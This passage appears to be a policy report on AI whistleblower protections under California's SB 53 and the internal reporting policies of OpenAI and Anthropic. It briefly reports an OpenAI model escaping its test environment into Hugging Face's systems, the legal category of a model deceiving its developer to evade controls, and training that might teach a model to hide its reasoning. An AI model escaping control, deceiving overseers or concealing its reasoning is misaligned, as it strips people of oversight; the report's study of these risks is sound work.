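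### What a developer must provide

Only a "large frontier developer" must run a channel. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A client alert, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), wrongly extends the duty to smaller developers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only OpenAI as publicly known to qualify in January 2026. The list has probably grown since. In June, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) said Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind would fall under a federal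 proposal with the same revenue threshold.

A company covered by the requirement must run a "reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can report anonymously. Every month it must tell the person who made the report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

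The monthly update requirement is stricter than the EU's whistleblower directive, which allows three months for feedback. A company must be able to reach anonymous reporters to update them, so in practice it needs a two-way system like the ones hotline vendors sell.

A developer does not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. At Barclays, Staley received a monthly report that listed the letters about his own hire. SB 53 would not have required the bank to show him that entry, but it would not have expressly forbidden it. The exception also does not address managers below that level, such as the one who decided to leave Ruth's safety report unchanged.

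SB 53 does not define "reasonable." LawAI points out that a company could put the channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report. The act also does not require an independent investigator or set a deadline for fixing anything.

All frontier developers, including those with less revenue, must tell covered employees about their rights. They can post a notice at work and send an equivalent to new and remote staff, or they can send a written notice once a year and have each employee acknowledge it. A company therefore has to either work out which employees are covered or notify everyone.

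### Who may use it

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and certain thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

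Ruth tests whether models help people make biological weapons, so she is almost certainly covered. Suppose Daniel, an engineer who maintains the company's computing cluster, notices after a release that one of the safety tests in the published report never ran. Assessing risk is not his job. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI argues that a broad reading could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, since theft of model weights is one of the listed incidents. Daniel might qualify on that reading, but he can't know until a court decides.

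Daniel could also rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law to a government agency, a boss or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 gave employees many more breaches to report by making it illegal for a large frontier developer to make a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, or to fail to follow its own published safety framework. The missing test could be evidence of either breach, so section 1102.5 would protect Daniel if he reported it.

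SB 53 guarantees the anonymous internal channel only to covered employees, so it does not clearly entitle other staff to use it. LawAI thinks that all staff would be protected if they used the channel to report a breach of law, because it leads to people with authority to investigate, but a company could still keep them out. That would be a mistake, because a company can't check whether an anonymous sender is a covered employee without learning something about them. Barclays had the same problem with a letter that claimed to come from a shareholder. A login that admitted only the safety team would solve this, but it would also narrow the possible senders to that team.

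Neither SB 53 nor the general law covers contractors, even though developers often hire them to look for dangerous behavior in models. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Outside firms that evaluate models have no protection either. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, note that a nondisclosure agreement can stop such a firm from taking an ignored warning to a regulator, or even to the developer's board.

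| Person | Guaranteed an anonymous channel | Protected when reporting a breach of law | Protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who tests models for dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel, who runs the computing cluster | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| A contractor who tests models | No | Not unless a court treats them as an employee | Not unless a court treats them as an employee |
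| An outside evaluation firm | No | No | No |

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. A risk counts as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

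The definition excludes some very serious dangers. It does not cover the risk that a criminal gang could use a model to shut down hospitals and kill hundreds of patients, because people would be directing the attack. It also does not cover a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over many separate incidents.

A danger of a kind the law covers may still be too small to qualify. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Escaping control is on California's list, but an employee who had foreseen the escape would also have needed reason to think that it could hurt more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

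Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls this standard unprecedented in whistleblower law and says it may discourage people with reasonable concerns from reporting them. LawAI makes a similar criticism and adds that New York protects warnings of significant harm to even one person. Whistleblowers need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the risk meets the definition, so Luskin goes too far in suggesting that they would have to show it does. Still, nobody can estimate with much confidence how many people an untested model might hurt, and a worried employee may decide not to report the concern.

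Ruth's case also shows a problem of timing. Three weeks before the release, her company has not yet published the false test result, so it may not have broken the law. She doesn't know that the model is dangerous either, only that nobody has tested it. If the company's safety framework set a deadline for the test and the deadline has passed, she has a breach to report. Otherwise her legal position would be clearest after the release, when a report could no longer keep the untested model off the market. The act requires only a good-faith belief to use the internal channel, and a sensible company would take her report before the release, but she would have to rely on her company to do so.

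### Protection against retaliation

No frontier developer, large or small, may retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. These protections do not cover reports to the press, even when the danger is imminent.

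Suppose Ruth's manager finds out that she made a report and gives her a bad review. In court, she would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the review. The company would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard, that it would have given her the same review anyway. She could ask for a temporary order while the case continued, and the judge would have to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal would not suspend the order. If she won, the court could make the company pay her legal fees.

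These terms are strong, but the act sets a lower standard for using the channel than for claiming protection from retaliation. Ruth can send an anonymous report in good faith, but if someone exposes her, she must also show that she had reasonable cause for her belief to claim that protection. LawAI notes that an employee who met only the lower standard would have used the channel properly but have no retaliation claim under this part of the act. LawAI also notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify anonymous senders. British bank rules have the same gap.

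The financial penalties are small. The maximum for retaliation or a missing channel is $10,000, according to LawAI, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that must have a channel. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large frontier developer does not publish required documents, makes false statements, does not report an incident or ignores its own framework, but that penalty does not cover the channel and retaliation rules, which are in the Labor Code.

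A lawsuit could cost a company much more, but how much is unclear. LawAI says a successful whistleblower would be entitled to damages. Luskin objects that the act does not specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and that it still permits agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. Employees would want to know which of them is right before deciding whether to report, but settling the question may take years of litigation.

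### The case for a narrow law

Earlier versions of the bill went further. In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill covered employees in general and some outside firms, and counted models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. By September the legislature had dropped contractors, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's September analysis says that these changes addressed the concerns of opponents. (Not every change narrowed the bill. The July version set the threshold at 100 deaths.)

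The best argument for the compromise is that it became law the year after Newsom vetoed a much broader bill, SB 1047. According to its preamble, the act should also avoid burdening smaller companies behind the leading developers.

There is also a substantive reason to limit who may report. LawAI, which criticizes the limit, grants that people who work on these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. This is a reasonable argument for limiting who can sue over a disputed forecast of catastrophe, but a much weaker one for limiting who can use an internal web form, because a mistaken report takes up only some of an investigator's time. People outside the safety team also sometimes have the evidence, as Daniel's case shows.

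### What outsiders can check

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to test its channel, survey its staff or publish any figures about reports. The quarterly reports go only to the company's officers and directors. That is still useful, since Wells Fargo's directors went years without a clear account of their bank's sales cases, but a board can receive quarterly reports even if employees are too afraid to use the channel. The July version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their safety protocols, but the legislature removed that requirement.

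The act requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that describes its "internal governance practices," and to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. A company that described its reporting channel in the framework would apparently have to run the channel as described or face the $1 million penalty, but it could leave the channel out of the framework.

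State agencies' first yearly reports are due from January 1, 2027. The attorney general will publish anonymized totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These totals may not include reports from people like Daniel. They will not include reports sent through companies' own channels, so nobody outside government will be able to compare the number of internal reports with the number sent to the attorney general, a comparison Thompson suggested for nuclear plants. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish similar totals for critical safety incidents. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but it is not required to review the definition of a covered employee.

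The act exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, so journalists can't obtain them that way. The exemption protects the people who sent the reports and keeps dangerous technical details private, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the state acted on a warning.

SB 53 lets covered employees use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the committee's September analysis, an older law requires the hotline to keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review. LawAI and Luskin are therefore not quite right to say that the state's side of the system lacks guarantees of confidentiality. However, the requirement covers only that first stage and does not guarantee anonymity.

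The state may also be unable to understand a report like Ruth's. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of employees at leading AI companies in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch's organization, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, ran the survey, and Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered. They also report that the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that the office has since been building an AI oversight program. Even with more expertise, the office would have no clear mandate to intervene against a danger that breaks no law, according to LawAI.

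No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. In February, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The lack of public cases could mean that developers are complying, that employees are not reporting, or that investigations are still confidential.

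### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU protects more people than California does. Its AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act, and the directive covers employees, contractors and former workers. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI. Under some conditions, including imminent danger to the public, the directive protects people who go to the press. But an EU whistleblower's report must be about a breach of the rules, whereas in California Ruth could in principle report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve one.

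The EU's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, has opened a reporting channel. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use it if no expert American body will take their concerns. SB 53 would not protect an engineer in San Francisco for doing so, because the office is neither a federal authority nor the state attorney general.

New York and Illinois have also passed safety laws for frontier models, but their general whistleblower laws matter more to someone like Ruth. New York's whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Illinois widened its whistleblower law in 2025 to protect employees who report such dangers. An engineer who moved from San Francisco to New York could gain protection for warnings about smaller risks but lose the guarantee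 of an anonymous channel with monthly updates.

### Bills in Congress

A federal law could fill most of the gaps in who is protected. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far. It would ban retaliation but would not replace California's requirement for a channel.

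The bill has not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley sought unanimous consent to speed up the original bill, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). At the start of December lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the defense bill. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

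SB 53 remains in force, but other proposals could weaken it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and a second attempt to override them, through that year's defense bill, also failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

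The latest attempt began in June 2026 with a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. They later split the draft into 11 bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Trahan's office said the act would leave the laws in California, New York and Illinois "federalized" (quoted in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

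How that would affect the channel is unclear. The June draft let states keep their labor protections, and California put the channel in its Labor Code, so the requirement might survive. But if Congress overrode the rest of SB 53, staff outside the safety team could no longer report most of the breaches of state law that they can report now.

Federal rules could also require the checks that California left out. The June draft required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months to check whether the developers were following their safety plans, and gave the auditors full access to records and staff, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If a company's plan included its reporting channel, the auditors could read the case files and interview staff who had never used the channel. Trahan has been reworking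 the FRONTIER Act to override only less strict state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1.

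## The reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic

SB 53 lets each developer design its own reporting channel, so an employee has to read the company's policy to learn who receives a report and what happens next. OpenAI has published its policy, and Anthropic has published the part that deals with catastrophic risk. Both companies accept anonymous reports and promise not to retaliate. Neither appears to have published the results of any test of its channel.

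### OpenAI's first policy

OpenAI has run an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024, according to its announcement of its current policy (OpenAI, 2026). It published its first policy in October 2024, after a controversy over agreements that restricted former employees from criticizing the company.

In that three-page document, OpenAI (2024) invited staff to take concerns to a manager, HR, the legal department or the Integrity Line. It promised a fair and timely investigation of alleged misconduct, including breaches of its AI safety policies. But it directed objections to business decisions, such as product launches, to the team responsible for the subject. If Ruth, the engineer in the earlier example, had worked at OpenAI and someone had classed her report as a complaint about a launch, it could have gone back to her own department.

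The policy set no deadlines. It stated that senders who gave their names "may" receive feedback, and it promised none to anonymous senders. But it did prohibit staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. Such a rule would have barred what Barclays' chief executive did in 2016, when he tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

### The 2026 revision

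OpenAI replaced this policy with a 13-page version (OpenAI, 2026) on January 12, 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the process | Unnamed "dedicated functions" | The Compliance team, which manages the Integrity Line and tracks each concern |
| Acknowledgment | No deadline | Within two business days for misconduct, as a goal |
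| Feedback | At OpenAI's discretion | An update within 30 days for misconduct; notice when the review ends for AI safety concerns |
| Check for retaliation afterwards | None | Compliance or others "may" contact the sender 30 to 45 days after some investigations close |
| AI safety concerns that break no rule | Treated as business or policy decisions | A separate category with its own review |
| Trying to identify an anonymous sender | Forbidden | No explicit ban |

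The new category covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. It is far wider than SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk because it sets no minimum size for the harm. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy for managing severe risks. Compliance discusses the concern with subject-matter experts and can then take it to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

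The review's weakness is its goal, which is to determine whether "the right decision makers" have made the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. Compliance can therefore close a concern once it is satisfied that the appropriate people knew about the risk and accepted it. This approach has some merit, because a compliance officer is in no position to overrule a safety team on how dangerous a model is, and making sure that leaders have the facts is worthwhile, as Wells Fargo's directors learned. But if an employee thinks the right people have made a reckless decision, the review will only confirm that those people made it.

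Ruth's report would fit both categories. A manager who knowingly leaves a false test result in a safety report may be committing misconduct, since OpenAI's definition includes intentional violations of its testing policies. If Compliance treated the report as misconduct, someone would check the investigators for conflicts of interest, gather documents and interview the people involved. If Compliance treated it as an AI safety concern, the experts might ask only whether the manager had the authority to postpone the test, and no deadline would apply even though the model would be on sale in three weeks. The policy does not explain how Compliance chooses between the categories or how a sender can object, so Ruth would be wise to describe the false entry as a violation and not merely as a risk.

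Even a misconduct case at OpenAI ends with the investigator reporting to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". The policy requires a check for conflicts of interest when the company assigns the case, but it includes no such check when the investigator reports to the manager.

OpenAI promises that it cannot access an Integrity Line report's metadata to identify the sender, and that it will ask any questions through the line. A manager could still identify the sender by reading the report and working out who was present at the events it describes. The 2024 ban on looking for the sender, which OpenAI has since dropped, would have helped prevent this. The 2026 definition of retaliation includes actions intended to discourage people from raising concerns, which might cover a search. But a manager could say the search was meant to protect a colleague, as Staley, the Barclays chief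 executive, did. Nothing suggests that OpenAI dropped the ban to permit searches, and it could restore the ban with little difficulty.

The definition of retaliation also excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exclusion is reasonable, because people who report problems can do their jobs badly too. But a bad performance review is one of the easiest ways to punish somebody without admitting it.

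### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who want to report problems, had evaluated the 2024 policy with outside experts, including the convenor of ISO's whistleblowing guideline, and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a preliminary assessment from late January, concludes that the new version significantly or partly addresses eight of these recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. It does not separate the recommendations OpenAI fully met from those it only partly met. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived, so the count of eight does not measure AIWI's influence on the new version.

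AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. It found the basic structure that SB 53 requires, but four of the law's duties were missing from the text:

- monthly updates to the sender during an investigation;
- quarterly reports to officers and directors;
- yearly notice to employees of their rights under the law;
- a separate process for reports about senior leaders.

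AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do all of this without having written it down. But an employee deciding whether to report can judge only by what OpenAI has written.

OpenAI's policy goes beyond the law by not limiting the anonymous line to people who work on catastrophic risks. Daniel, the computing engineer in the earlier example, could use it without wondering whether he was a "covered employee." Contractors can use it too, although OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first if the matter is not an emergency and does not involve OpenAI's employees.

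AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from the legal department, HR and executives. A sender who disagrees with the outcome has no right of appeal. Only the European appendix promises to get the sender's consent before revealing their identity. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be binding beyond what the law already requires, because American technology companies generally reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. OpenAI might also be able to withhold internal discussions of a report from a court by claiming they were confidential legal advice.

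AIWI therefore advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers try their employer first. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, three-quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had done so. People who report internally would therefore make up most of the retaliation cases even if doing so carried no extra risk. The advice is still sound, because a lawyer can tell someone like Daniel which protections he has before he needs them.

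### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy" in December 2025. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, although SB 53 was due to take effect two weeks later.

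Anthropic staff can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, a hotline vendor. Under the December policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they were about Kaplan. AIWI noted that research partners and outside evaluators also seemed to be allowed to use the channel, which would be valuable because SB 53 does not protect them.

The Responsible Scaling Officer was an awkward choice of recipient because the officer carries out the RSP and approves model releases. A report that Anthropic had broken the RSP would often be about a decision the officer had made or approved. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also had staff anonymously notify the officer.

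Anthropic has since changed this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and includes these commitments:

- Staff can choose who receives a report. The choices include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer.
- If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient will be a member of the board.
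- Anthropic will investigate promptly, correct what it substantiates and document its findings.
- The board will receive quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not Anthropic substantiated them.
- The board will hear promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and Anthropic may also tell the public.

The choice of recipients probably dates from February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole RSP, since the change log mentions no later change to the reporting process. That choice is an improvement, and so is telling the board about unsubstantiated reports, because several about the same team would deserve a director's attention. But the RSP does not require the board member who receives a report about the officer to be independent of management. It also doesn't set a deadline for investigations or promise the sender a reply. Anthropic handles some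 legal requirements in separate documents, so the monthly updates that SB 53 requires may be covered in one of those.

Anthropic also commits not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Anyone who signs an Anthropic agreement with a non-disparagement clause can still disclose that the clause exists.

### What counts as a breach

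The February rewrite also changed what staff can report, without requiring a change to the hotline. Earlier versions of the RSP committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The new version separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments."

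Suppose an Anthropic researcher believes that the next model is too dangerous to train. In 2025 the researcher might have argued that training would break the RSP because the safeguards were inadequate. Since February there may be no breach to report if Anthropic assesses the risk, publishes its reasoning and gets the right approvals. The researcher can still object openly, and Anthropic's unpublished policies may offer another route. Ruth would have an easier time, because the RSP requires Anthropic's periodic risk reports to document how it evaluated each model and what it found. A false test result due to go into one of those reports would be a fairly clear violation.

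OpenAI accepts reports of almost any safety concern but does not promise to investigate them. Anthropic promises an investigation, but only of breaches of its own rules. Employees would be better off with a channel that accepted as wide a range of concerns as OpenAI's and promised to investigate them, as Anthropic's does.

The RSP's rules on sharing risk reports also affect anonymity, though they aren't about reporting concerns. Until July 2026, Anthropic was committed to sharing unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. It now commits to sharing them with at least 200 employees, because some of the material is highly sensitive. Anthropic relies on these readers to speak up if the public version leaves out too much. With fewer readers, fewer people can notice a misleading omission, and anyone who reports one is easier to identify.

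Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for "concerning behavior by insiders", among other things. This is a sensible precaution against spies and misbehaving models, but the same logs could show who opened a test file the day before an anonymous report mentioned it. Anthropic promises in its RSP to protect reporters from retaliation, but the policy contains no rule against using the logs to identify them.

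### Promised tests without published results

Anthropic has promised more checking of its channel than OpenAI has. Its reporting policy provides for "periodic testing of the Hotline", and AIWI quotes a commitment to verify compliance through monitoring and through internal and external reviews. An established vendor runs the system, but testing would still be worthwhile because Soltes found faults in vendor-run hotlines too.

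The RSP also commits Anthropic to commission, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The reviewer could confirm that staff had a choice of recipients and that the board received its four updates. The review will focus on procedure, not "substantive outcomes", so it might not examine whether an investigator reached the right answer. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the reporting process is one of the "main" commitments.

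No results from these tests or reviews appear to be public. OpenAI's policy does not mention tests, performance indicators or regular figures for the board. Companies in other industries publish such information. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

Many of the current and former AI company staff and contractors AIWI interviewed did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures. A former employee said that managers were automatically notified when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not report how many people it interviewed, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to it. Still, a company could quickly check whether its training system sends managers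 that notice.

### What other developers have disclosed

Most other leading developers have published much less. In January 2026 AIWI reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. A month earlier it had grouped the French developer Mistral with them and said that these companies had published either nothing or only fragments. In its transparency table, AIWI credits all of them with disclosing that a policy exists, but that gives outsiders almost no information about the policy's quality.

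The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers about their policies for its winter 2025 index. OpenAI linked to its public policy. xAI and Anthropic, which had not yet published its policy, replied that they had private ones. The Chinese developer Z.ai chose not to answer.

Companies could also disclose details through the index's survey. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) notes on the answers, Anthropic used the survey to describe who its policy covered, how it technically protected confidentiality and what protection it gave people who reported outside the company. A developer that doesn't want to publish its policy could at least disclose these details in a survey.

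In an earlier round, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies with private policies why they kept them private. xAI answered that its policy applied only to its own employees. This is a poor reason, since OpenAI published its policy, which is also written for its own workers. People considering a job at xAI might want to read the policy before they join, and outsiders cannot point out a missing deadline or a conflict of interest in a document they haven't seen.

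AIWI cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. The evaluation covered Google as a company, not the AI researchers at Google DeepMind in particular.

### METR's question to Anthropic

An outside reviewer has asked Anthropic directly about whistleblowing at least once. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI models, spent two months reviewing an Anthropic report that rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models as very low. METR, which agreed that the risk was low, asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it depended on.

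According to the appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic stated that its whistleblowing policies applied to the risk report and that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

This was narrower than the question, because an employee who thought the report was misleading might have complained without alleging a breach of the RSP. A count of zero also can't show whether staff felt safe reporting. METR does not mention seeing any case files.

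Interviews with staff might have helped settle this. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system, and METR could also contact other employees privately. But METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It intended that interview to check Anthropic's answers to technical questions about the model, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

A follow-up changed Anthropic's answer to one of those technical questions. Anthropic at first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to hide its thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. An honest first answer about whistleblowing could also be wrong, for example if an employee had raised a concern with a manager who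 never recorded it. The review mentions no similar second look at the whistleblowing answer.

METR's question was still a good one. It took Anthropic little effort to answer, and the answer is now on record. If an employee's report from that period later came to light, people could compare it with that answer.

### Claude's review of a risk report

Anthropic tried another kind of check in August 2026. It gave its Claude Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft of a new risk report misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

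The review took 24 minutes. It began by acknowledging that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful but made three criticisms:

- One section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
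- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the official estimate of the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

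This tested whether an official account matched the company's own records, a comparison nobody made for Wells Fargo's board in 2015. It did not test the reporting channel, and Anthropic chose the reviewer, the question and the records, and could have decided not to publish the answer. A model could compare a hotline's case files with the board's quarterly updates in the same way, much faster than a law firm, but it can't find a concern that an employee never wrote down. A model that can read everybody's messages might also be very good at working out who wrote an anonymous report, so an employer would need to keep the two jobs strictly apart.

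The same risk report describes a problem that lasted a long time before Anthropic found it. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse. The public does not know whether anyone tried to report the missing filters. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and some contractors may have been able to notice the problem. People that far from the company can report such problems only if they know that a channel exists and that they may use it. Separately, Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors had used models on the same platforms without authorization.

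### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

According to Common Dreams, The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The three were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident, and Korbak was their main technical contact.

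The researchers say the stated reasons were pretexts. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He had been warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believes it fired him for those warnings.

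KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. In the same article, Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

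On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before he shared it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that the three denied being the source of a leak to the press. They also wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with" board members and top executives, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

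OpenAI rejects this account. In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each of the three had violated policies more than once. It also said that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside assessors, and that it was completing contracts with some.

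Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said he would demand transparency from OpenAI. No court, regulator or outside investigator appears to have published a finding by early December 2026.

Both sides agree that at least part of the dispute concerns the handling of information, including contact with an outside safety group. They disagree about whether the researchers had permission and whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone less critical for the same conduct. An independent person could check much of this by reading the investigation file, asking the board members what they knew and looking at how OpenAI had treated similar violations. OpenAI has a fair argument for keeping employment matters private, but it is a weaker reason for not telling the researchers themselves. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns.

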